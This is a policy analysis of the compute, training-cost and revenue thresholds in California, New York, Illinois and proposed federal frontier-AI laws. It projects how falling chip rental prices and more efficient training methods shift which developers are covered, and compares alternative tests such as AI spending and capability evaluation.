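The sources differ on how much the B200's rental price rose. Silicon Data reported a rise only from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80 by August. Part of the gap is probably due to timing, because the price kept rising. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put it at $9.52 on 28 November.

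*Какая амортизация GPU?* suggests another cause, which connects two rows of the first table. More efficient models can do more with an old chip, which raises demand for old chips and the rents they bring. Economists call this the Jevons effect. If that is happening here, better methods have helped keep the price of an operation high and delayed the point at which the cost condition exempts anyone.

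The price of computing performance fell more for buyers of chips than for renters. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA's GB300 delivered about 2.6 times as much peak performance per dollar of purchase price in late 2025 as the H100 had a year earlier. A cost condition based on purchase prices would therefore take much more compute to meet now. SB 1047 used rental prices, which happened to stay stable, though its drafters could hardly have known that they would.

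### Projections to 2030

In March, SemiAnalysis correctly judged that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall, but it also said that the arrival of large clusters of new chips could ease the shortage. The next table starts from the October 2026 transaction price and assumes that rents resume their decline from there. The slow case uses the 30 percent annual decline in Epoch AI's forecasts. The 45 percent case assumes that rents follow the recent trend in purchase prices. The fast case assumes 8-bit training and a 60 percent annual decline, which is near the top of Epoch AI's range after adding inflation back in.

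| Case | Cost of 10^26 operations, October 2026 | Cost condition becomes binding | Effective threshold, October 2030 | The same, with 3 percent inflation adjustment since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: 16-bit, 30 percent a year | $190 million | Spring 2029 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 |
| Original rate: 16-bit, 35 percent | $190 million | End of 2028 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| Recent purchase trend: 16-bit, 45 percent | $190 million | Summer 2028 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
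| Fast: 8-bit, 60 percent | $95 million | Already binding | 6.8 × 10^26 | 7.9 × 10^26 |

If rental prices don't fall at all, the threshold for 16-bit training stays at 10^26. Without the shortage, it would have reached about 3.5 × 10^26 by autumn 2030 under the original projection, so two years of steady prices roughly halved the rise.

Even in the fast case, the largest developers stay covered. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Another year of growth at that rate would produce a run of 2.5 × 10^27 operations, three times the highest threshold in the table. On these numbers, SB 1047's cost condition would have exempted developers that trained just past 10^26 operations several years after the leaders did. Supporters of the bill worried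 in 2024 that the condition would leave it with little effect, though some of them may have wanted to exempt these later developers.

SB 1047 would also have treated identical models differently depending on when they were trained. It fixed the price of compute at the start of training, so a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations in 2024 would have stayed covered for as long as anyone used it. An equally large model trained in 2030, at any of the rates above, would not have been covered.

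### Fewer operations for the same capability

The cost condition shifts the line between covered and uncovered models by a factor of between 1 and 8 by 2030. Better methods shift it more, and do so under all the state laws.

By methods researchers mean everything except the hardware: the design of the model, the choice and cleaning of data, the way training proceeds. Suppose that improvements cut the operations needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. A capability that took 10^26 operations then takes

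10^26 ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25

two years later. At the October 2026 price that run costs about $21 million. It is below the compute line by a factor of nine, and a second condition joined by "and" cannot bring it back.

Threefold is a round figure in the middle of a wide range. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites estimates from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year and says that the pace is not well determined. The table applies this range to a capability that first needed exactly 10^26 operations.

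| Yearly gain from methods | Operations needed after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.1 × 10^25 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 5.3-fold | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 70 after four years, too much for a precise forecast. But all of them show costs falling, and even the slowest decline would put the model well below the cost threshold within two years.

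The further a model's training compute is above 10^26 operations, the longer it takes before its abilities can be matched with less than that. At the same range of yearly efficiency gains, matching Grok 4 with fewer than 10^26 operations should become possible between 1 and 2.75 years after its release in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 seems to have done so in six months, with perhaps 1/86 of Grok 4's compute. Even a 5.3-fold yearly gain would explain only a 2.3-fold reduction in that time.

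So there must be other explanations. The Grok 4 estimate is speculative, and Moonshot may have learned from the outputs of stronger models. Grok 4 may also have used computing power inefficiently. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that the main stage of Grok 4's training used more data than any other model's, yet assessments did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. The article adds that some people suspect xAI lacked other laboratories' improvements in method. An average rate of progress is a poor guide to how fast a rival can match one particular model, especially an inefficient one.

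Some much higher figures measure the fall in the price of running a finished model rather than the cost of training one. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI puts the fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. These declines reflect cheaper chips, smaller models and possibly thinner profit margins, as well as better methods. They are relevant to how cheaply an attacker could use a capability, but they don't belong in the formula for training cost.

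Over the four years to October 2030, cheaper computing raises SB 1047's effective threshold from 1 × 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^26 operations, at a rate of 35 percent a year. If training methods also improve threefold each year, one operation in 2030 will achieve as much as 81 did in 2026. A developer could then stay outside SB 1047 with a model that would have taken about 1.4 × 10^28 operations to train in 2026, and nearly all of that increase comes from better methods. SB 53 has no cost condition, so cheaper computing doesn't raise its threshold, but the 81-fold gain from better methods applies in full. The two effects are of similar size only if methods improve at the slowest rate and computing gets cheaper at the fastest, which gives about 10-fold and 7-fold respectively.

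The strongest models should still be covered, because leading laboratories use better methods mainly to build stronger models. The same Transformer article quotes an Anthropic researcher, Sholto Douglas, on the experiments a laboratory needs before it commits to a large run. The models that fall outside the laws are those that match last year's capabilities at lower cost. How much that matters depends on whether a capability that worried legislators in one year is still dangerous two years later, when defenders have had the same tools for some time. Defenders may well have caught up on cyberattacks, but there is less reason for optimism about help with a pathogen, because a vaccine takes longer to prepare than a software patch.

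From 2027 a state agency could have lowered SB 1047's compute figure as methods improved, but it could not have changed the dollar figures, which would have blocked most of the benefit. If the agency had lowered the compute figure to 10^25 to catch the cheaper model, the effective threshold would have been the larger of 10^25 and the compute that $100 million buys. At the October 2026 price, that is about 5.2 × 10^25 operations in 16-bit numbers and about 10^26 in 8-bit numbers. The agency could therefore have cut the threshold by about half for 16-bit training but left it almost unchanged for 8-bit training. As prices fell, $100 million would have bought more compute, and the agency could have lowered the threshold by even less. This is a stronger objection to the cost condition than its effect on the original 10^26 line, and it gives better support to Mowshowitz's complaint about the change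 in 2024.

### New York's running total

The RAISE Act as passed had the same shifting threshold for models trained from scratch. Using published prices would have delayed the shift. At the advertised October 2026 price, the cost condition would have become binding in autumn 2029, after three years of 35 percent annual gains. That is about ten months later than at the transaction price.

The act's running total could only rise, so a developer that kept spending on frontier models would eventually pass $100 million. That is a small sum for the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity was equivalent to 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Renting one percent of the 2025 capacity at the market price for about three months would cost $100 million.

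A developer that only distils other companies' models takes longer to pass $100 million in total spending. If it spends $10 million a year, it does so in its eleventh year. If it starts at $10 million and doubles its spending every year, it does so in its fourth.

That assumes the models would still count, and many would not. The $5 million minimum for distilled models implied its own compute threshold, the number of operations $5 million could buy, which rose as computing got cheaper. In October 2026, $5 million bought about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 16-bit numbers. After four years of 35 percent annual gains in operations per dollar, it would buy 8.6 × 10^24.

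Better methods would have reduced this clause's coverage even faster. In the earlier example, a laboratory spends $20 million distilling a small model for everyday use. If methods improve threefold and price-performance improves by 35 percent, an equivalent model would cost a quarter as much in about a year, or $5 million, and fall outside the act. The main $100 million condition at least applied to runs that developers were making larger every year. Developers distill models to make them cheaper, so a minimum cost was a poor way to define which distilled models were worth regulating.

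Falling prices would not have freed companies from duties they already had. A company that spent $175 million on 10^26 operations in 2024 would have remained a large developer, while a newcomer that performed as many operations for $58 million in October 2030 would have had no frontier model and therefore no duties. This would have favoured late entrants over early ones, whether or not the late entrants were small.

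### How many models will pass 10^26

SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have no cost condition, so they cover more models as computing gets cheaper. The National Law Review (2026) warns that Illinois's thresholds may capture additional developers as computing costs decline.

In May 2025, Epoch AI forecast how many models would exceed each compute threshold. It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs, and assumed that other models would be spread out below the largest one much as they have been since 2010.

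| Start of year | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | – | 10 | – |
| 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| 2028 | – | 80 | – |
| 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The scenarios differ mainly in how much money goes into training. Investment in the largest cluster levels off at about $30 billion in the conservative scenario and reaches $1 trillion in the aggressive one.

The count so far is well short of the median projection. Epoch AI's list of large models, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 operations but only two above 10^26, Grok-3 and a speculative entry for Claude Opus 4. Grok 4 brings the total to three. Including the four newer leading models for which Epoch AI has no compute figure would bring it to seven, but this generously assumes that all four passed 10^26. In July 2026, Mondaq (2026) also wrote that only a handful of models exceeded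 the threshold. It cited analysts' projections of 30 and 200, which match Epoch AI's and are presumably the same numbers, so they add no independent support.

There may be many more such models whose developers have not disclosed the compute, and this certainly explains part of the shortfall. The forecast may also have been too high, though not because developers lacked hardware. A fleet equivalent to 1.7 million H100s could perform 10^26 operations in under two days. The forecast's conservative scenario assumed disappointing investment, whereas OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If developers have made few very large runs, they have chosen to use their computing for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

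The statutes may also reach some models that Epoch AI's forecast leaves out. Epoch AI counts each large training run once and ignores later versions built on it, while SB 53 includes a developer's later training in its cumulative compute count.

In the median forecast, 10^26 operations is an average amount for a notable model in 2030, and only 11 notable models are within a factor of ten of the largest run. The California Department of Technology, which has to review SB 53's definitions, says the aim is a definition that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". Most of the 235 models in the forecast would not fit that description, even if they arrive several years later than predicted.

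A cost condition would have reduced the number of covered models, but under Epoch AI's median forecast, SB 1047 would still have covered more than 100 by 2030, apart from any that the agency's own changes removed. The forecast has more than 100 models above 10^27 operations by then, and the highest threshold in the earlier projections was 7.9 × 10^26.

### Revenue drifts upward

The $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 and its copies is fixed, so inflation very slowly extends the test to smaller developers. At 3 percent inflation, $500 million would be worth about $430 million in original dollars after five years and $370 million after ten. A developer whose revenue grew only with inflation would need more than three years to go from $450 million to $500 million.

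The table shows how many years of sales growth a developer needs to reach $500 million in annual revenue from three starting points. The last row uses the growth rate from Anthropic's listing filing.

| Yearly growth | From $10 million | From $50 million | From $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent (inflation only) | 132 years | 78 years | 31 years |
| Doubling | 5.6 years | 3.3 years | 1.3 years |
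| Tripling | 3.6 years | 2.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Twelvefold (Anthropic, 2024 to 2025) | 1.6 years | 0.9 years | 0.4 years |

Waiting for the next 1 January can add most of another year before the full duties begin.

Established laboratories already far exceed the $500 million revenue threshold. SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and over $25 billion by March 2026. At the March rate, the company takes in $500 million in a little over seven days. No plausible inflation or market downturn would bring such a company back under the threshold, and neither would raising the threshold to $1 billion.

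The revenue condition will soon exempt none of the developers that exist now, but cheaper computing will also create new developers that qualify for the exemption. If 10^26 operations cost $58 million in 2030, or $15 million in the fast case, a startup that has raised $100 million can train a frontier model while it has hardly any sales. Even if its revenue then doubles every year from $10 million, it will spend more than five years in the lower tier. The exempt group will grow if new developers cross the compute threshold faster than existing ones cross the revenue threshold, and shrink if they cross it more slowly.

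Few if any low-revenue laboratories seem to be at the frontier today. SemiAnalysis notes that new laboratories are raising money and competing for chips. However, Thinking Machines Lab, one of the best known, is far behind. FutureSearch (2026) reports that in October its two best models scored 25 and 26 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while the top five models scored between 54 and 58 and Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46. These scores do not show whether Thinking Machines has passed 10^26 operations, but they are some evidence that no low-revenue laboratory has reached the frontier yet.

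By 2030 many developers could be above the compute threshold, most of them repeating what the leaders had done years before. The revenue condition would then serve the purpose described in SB 53's findings, which is to spare smaller companies behind the frontier from the heavier duties. It barely serves that purpose in 2026. However, a well-funded laboratory without customers will stay out of the upper tier until it starts to sell something, regardless of inflation or growth in the industry's revenue.

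## How the tests can be revised, and what could replace them

Only a new law can change SB 53's compute or revenue threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but legislators can ignore them. The simplest way to cover a laboratory that has investors but no customers would be to let heavy spending on AI qualify a developer in place of high revenue. That would still miss an efficient developer whose training run stays below 10^26 operations. Covering that developer would require a lower compute threshold or a test of what the model can do, which nobody can complete before the model exists.

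### Who can change the figures

SB 1047 would have let regulators change its compute thresholds without a vote in the legislature. According to Inside Global Tech, the Government Operations Agency would have had to issue new regulations on the thresholds by 1 January 2027, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency would have had no power to change the bill's dollar thresholds.

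SB 53 gives the Department of Technology only an advisory role. State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the department to assess recent evidence each year and report to the legislature on any changes it recommends to what counts as a frontier model, a frontier developer or a large frontier developer. The first report was still outstanding in August 2026, according to State of California's *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports.

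Even if legislators amended the act in 2027, the change would normally not take effect until January 2028, a year after the report. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the computing needed for a given capability would fall by two-thirds in that time. California can pass an urgency bill that takes effect at once, but only with a two-thirds majority.

New York and Illinois wrote the same two figures into their own statutes, so amending California's law would not change theirs. If California alone lowered its revenue threshold to $100 million, a developer with $300 million in revenue would have the full duties in California and the lighter ones in the other two states. Its safety framework would be public everywhere, but only California could fine the developer for violating it.

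The current definitions also limit the evidence available for the annual review. Only large frontier developers send the state summaries of their risk assessments, so the department will know least about the smaller developers whose exemption it has to judge. It must take input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies, which may provide some of the missing information.

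### What the definitions are supposed to achieve

Under Section 22757.14, "frontier model" is meant to cover foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to cover developers of those models "who are themselves at the frontier", and "large frontier developer" to cover well-resourced frontier developers.

Revising the definition of frontier developers to match the legislature's aim could shrink the lower tier. A company that in 2030 repeats a 2025 training run of more than 10^26 operations will owe the lighter duties under the present definition, but it will not be at the frontier. Revising the definition of large developers to match the legislature's aim could expand the upper tier. A laboratory with $3 billion in the bank is well-resourced in any ordinary sense, and the section does not mention revenue, so the department could recommend a condition on spending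 or assets without departing from that aim.

The table scores the four tests on the aim for large developers and on the section's practical criteria, which are how early the result can be known, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. The scores are judgements because the section doesn't provide a scale.

| Test | Knowable before training | Simple to determine | Verifiable by outsiders | Identifies well-resourced developers |
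|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute over 10^26 operations | Good | Fair | Poor | Fair, and worse as computing gets cheaper |
| Training cost over $100 million | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good |
| Aggregate spend over $100 million | Fair | Poor | Poor | Fair |
| Revenue over $500 million | Fair | Good for most companies | Good for listed companies, poor for private ones | Fair |

Compute is the measure developers can best know in advance, because they plan their computing before training starts. The training-cost tests also depend on the market price of that computing, which a developer can look up at the start but may have to defend later.

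A developer cannot always predict from its revenue which duties will apply when it releases a model, because the project may run into a new calendar year. Suppose a developer had revenue of $300 million in 2026, starts a training run in October 2027 and releases the model in April 2028. Its 2026 revenue puts it in the lower tier when training starts, but its duties at release depend on its 2027 revenue, which it does not yet know in October.

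Revenue is the simplest test to apply to a company with ordinary sales and no complicated ownership. The compute test is harder because the act does not settle whose operations count when one company fine-tunes another's model. The training-cost test is the hardest of the four when a company trains only one model, since reasonable assumptions give very different costs for the same run. The aggregate-spend test requires repeating that calculation for every frontier model a developer has trained.

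Outsiders can check a listed company's revenue in its published accounts, but they may have to wait for a private company's. Anthropic disclosed its 2024 revenue in a 2026 filing, a year after a regulator would have needed it. Compute is harder to check because many developers never publish it and outside estimates are rough. To check a training cost, an outsider needs a price as well as the compute or chip-hours.

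The training-cost test best identifies well-resourced developers because it measures the resources a developer has used, wherever the money came from. The aggregate-spend test also measures resources used, but it would have counted old spending forever, even for a company that had since run out of money. A revenue test misses companies that rely on investment instead of revenue.

The section also requires the department to align its recommendation with any definition adopted in a federal law or regulation, as far as the act's purposes allow. This requirement could override these comparisons, so a federal threshold could become California's even if Congress did not preempt the state law.

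### What the November 2026 recommendations cover

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on implementing SB 53, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years. But the statute fixes the definitions, so unless legislators amend it, officials can only decide how to interpret terms such as "control" and "gross revenues". The report's summary names three tasks for later policy, none of which is changing the size of the upper tier: better evaluation of models, enough information on serious incidents, and a response to AI systems that automate AI research.

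The other document is a set of recommendations that Governor Newsom commissioned after the summer's security incidents. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November to examine at least four changes to state law. One would place independent verifiers on site at "all large frontier developers", so it would apply only above the revenue threshold. Another would require a "kill switch" for frontier models. Because that requirement would depend on the model, it could apply to a laboratory with no sales. The four changes do not include one to the definition of a large frontier developer.

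Published accounts of the resulting recommendations describe their scope differently. The Governor of California's press release of 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), promises baseline standards for "all AI developers". UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu report, describes standards for major developers of advanced models. The narrower description is more plausible, because the press release's wording, taken literally, would require independent safety testing even for a two-person company that makes a spam filter.

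The main proposals listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* would impose much heavier duties without changing the compute or revenue threshold. Independent auditors would test models, developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and state officials could order an emergency shutdown. All of these changes require legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority.

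The revenue condition would matter more if the duties were heavier. Under SB 53, a laboratory below the $500 million revenue threshold does not have to write a framework or some of the reports. If legislators attached mandatory testing to the same threshold, that laboratory would also be exempt from the only outside check on its model.

A revenue test is an especially poor way to decide who must make the proposed disclosures about automated AI research. The press release describes a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. CalMatters adds that developers would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. A company can automate its research internally without selling anything, so a laboratory that spends its whole budget this way could have no revenue at all.

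### Counting spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing coverage on a company's annual spending on AI research and development. This test would cover a laboratory that spends heavily on research but has not yet made a sale. Used without a compute threshold, it would also cover every model a qualifying company makes, including small ones. It would leave out a company that trains one frontier model cheaply and spends little on research afterwards.

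Anthropic's July 2025 transparency proposal offered research or capital spending as an alternative to revenue. Counting both kinds of spending makes sense because a developer that builds its own data centres has large capital costs, while one that rents computing may have almost none. The California Assembly committee took its first $100 million figure from this proposal but adopted only the revenue test. It could have avoided the gap for pre-revenue developers by adopting the spending alternative as well.

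In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in June 2026 that put its main duties on developers with revenues over $500 million and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. On 23 July they introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, which no longer used California's revenue and compute test.

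The new bill, the FRONTIER Act, sorts frontier developers into three tiers. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a large developer has gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending. A very large developer has revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending. All other frontier developers are in the lowest tier, and developers in each higher tier also have all the duties of the tiers below. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) adds that the bill starts from a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and lets the Commerce Department adjust its thresholds by regulation.

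The bill's tiers depend on money, and its compute threshold is only a rough guide to capability. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, instead describes the bill's duties as depending on what a system can do.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published on Rep. Trahan's website, counts amounts "paid or incurred" for AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for them. A developer can't stay under the threshold by spreading the cost of a data centre over ten years in its accounts. It also doesn't need to use an average cloud price, because the bill counts the developer's actual spending.

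Some costs will still be hard to classify. Suppose a developer pays $1.6 billion for a data centre that both trains models and serves customers. If 60 percent of the cost counts as development, its spending is $960 million and it is not a large developer. At 65 percent, its spending is $1.04 billion and it may be one. The definition also counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer at $990 million could enter the higher tier by spending another $10 million on safety tests. This is a small flaw, and excluding those costs would probably create more arguments about classification than it prevented.

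For the very large tier, the bill counts spending by a company and its affiliates over the preceding 36 months, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary by Amuse on X. A three-year period avoids both a permanent total, as in New York, and a one-year figure that can change sharply. Even a leading company can fall below this tier's revenue threshold. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of about $4.6 billion would have left it just short, although its 2026 sales are far above $5 billion.

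According to the same commentary, a new laboratory might run out of money before it could understand its obligations, budget for them and meet them. Large developers would need annual audits, and only very large ones would need licensed verification organisations to judge whether their safety plans are adequate. A company that has spent $1 billion can pay an auditor, but the qualified auditors may all be busy with bigger clients. A shortage of auditors is a better reason to phase in the audits than to exempt the company from writing a plan.

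The bill's effect on state law is unsettled. Saxena reported in September that, according to Trahan's office, it would have federalised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. By the end of November, Trahan was reworking it to override only less stringent state laws, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), which cites Politico.

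That comparison would be awkward for the financial tests because neither law's test is stricter for every company. California's is stricter for a company with $600 million in revenue and $700 million in AI spending, while the federal test is stricter for one with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in AI spending.

### Indexing the figures

Legislators could keep the present tests and adjust the figures automatically. Adjusting the revenue threshold for consumer price inflation, as SB 1047 did with its dollar figures, would change little. At 3 percent a year, $500 million would become about $580 million after five years. A developer whose revenue doubles every year would grow from $500 million to $580 million in about 11 weeks.

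Indexing the compute threshold would matter much more, but whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If the law should keep covering models as capable as those that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026, and training methods become three times as efficient each year, the threshold should fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 by 2028. If the law should cover only frontier models, and the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, it should rise to 2.5 × 10^27 by 2028, which is 225 times the other figure.

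Section 22757.14 is meant to reach models at the frontier, which is a reason for raising the threshold. The legislature also found that weaker models may one day pose catastrophic risk, which is a reason for lowering it. No single index can address both concerns, but separate tiers could. Developers would also find it hard to predict a threshold tied to the largest training run, because it would depend on a rival's confidential information, unless the state announced a figure each year.

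### Testing what a model can do

The governor's 2025 working group proposed looking beyond compute. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, thresholds would draw on a model's capabilities (such as its benchmark results), its downstream impact (such as the number of commercial users) and its level of risk. Regulators would update the thresholds as the technology changed.

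*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a federal proposal, would make the level of hazard the main trigger. Federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies would define a scale of AI hazards, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the safeguards each level requires. They would publish the scale within six months. It is modelled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

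The comparison with biosafety is imperfect because a laboratory usually knows which pathogen it will handle before it starts work, and can prepare the right room. A developer learns what its model can do only during and after training. It could test partly trained versions and stop to add safeguards, but it could not be sure of its legal duties before training began. Being able to determine those duties in advance is one of the criteria in section 22757.14.

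A test can also miss an ability that someone later finds a way to use, so a model might move up the scale after its developer has published the weights.

Outsiders can verify a capability condition more easily than a compute threshold when a model has been released. AISI and CAISI tested Chinese open-weight models without needing to know how many operations their developers had used. To test an unreleased model, outsiders would need access from the company, which the November recommendations would give to licensed verifiers.

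### Three developers under each design

Three hypothetical developers show how much depends on a test's design. A laboratory has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $350 million, on the base-case assumptions. It has revenue of $5 million and spent $1.2 billion on AI development last year and $2 billion over three years. A company has trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $210 million. It has revenue of $600 million and spent $300 million on AI development last year and $700 million over three years. An efficient developer has used better methods to train a comparable model from scratch with 2 × 10^25 operations for $35 million. It has revenue of $200 million and spent $100 million on AI development last year.

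None of them has affiliates. The $1 billion figure for annual spending and the compute threshold of 10^25 in the last row are illustrative. The FRONTIER Act row assumes that the three-year period applies to both upper tiers.

| Design | Pre-revenue laboratory | Company with $600 million revenue | Efficient developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| RAISE Act as passed | Covered, mainly on deployment | Covered, mainly on deployment | Not covered |
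| SB 53 and its copies | Lighter duties | Full duties | Not covered |
| SB 53 with revenue indexed at 3 percent | Lighter duties | Full duties for about six years if revenue stays flat | Not covered |
| AI research spending over $1 billion a year, no compute condition | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 10^26 operations, and either $500 million revenue or $1 billion annual AI spending | Full duties | Full duties | Not covered |
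| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Lowest tier | Lowest tier | Not covered |
| Capability condition alone | Covered if its model is hazardous | Covered if its model is hazardous | Covered if its model is hazardous |
| 10^25 operations, then a capability test | Must test; further duties depend on the result | Must test; further duties depend on the result | Must test; further duties depend on the result |

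The FRONTIER Act puts both the laboratory and the company in its lowest tier because a developer must meet both a spending test and a revenue test to be placed higher. The laboratory meets only the spending test, and the company meets only the revenue test. The bill's $50 million revenue threshold would still end the laboratory's exemption sooner than a $500 million threshold would. If the laboratory's revenue doubled every year, it would reach $50 million in a little over three years and $500 million in more than six and a half.

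Adding AI spending as an alternative test in SB 53 brings the laboratory into the upper tier and keeps the company there. A startup that trains a model for $60 million in 2030 would still have only the lighter duties. Of the financial designs in the table, this one comes closest to the stated aim of covering well-resourced frontier developers. Its main drawback is that the state would have to define AI spending and check it at private companies.

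Changing the dollar figures in SB 53 would not cover a developer that trains its models efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold. The research-spending trigger would cover that developer if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research, but its efficiency makes spending that much less likely.

The lower threshold in the last row covers the efficient developer's run and relies on a test to determine whether the model is dangerous. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, so the number of tests would have been manageable then. But more small companies would have to pay for a test, since a run of 10^25 operations costs only about $18 million.

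Even that threshold may be too high, since Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4 but would probably have fallen below it. The threshold would have to keep falling as methods improved. A regulator could lower it every year if it had the power to revise it, as SB 1047 provided for compute figures. Under SB 53, each reduction would need another bill.
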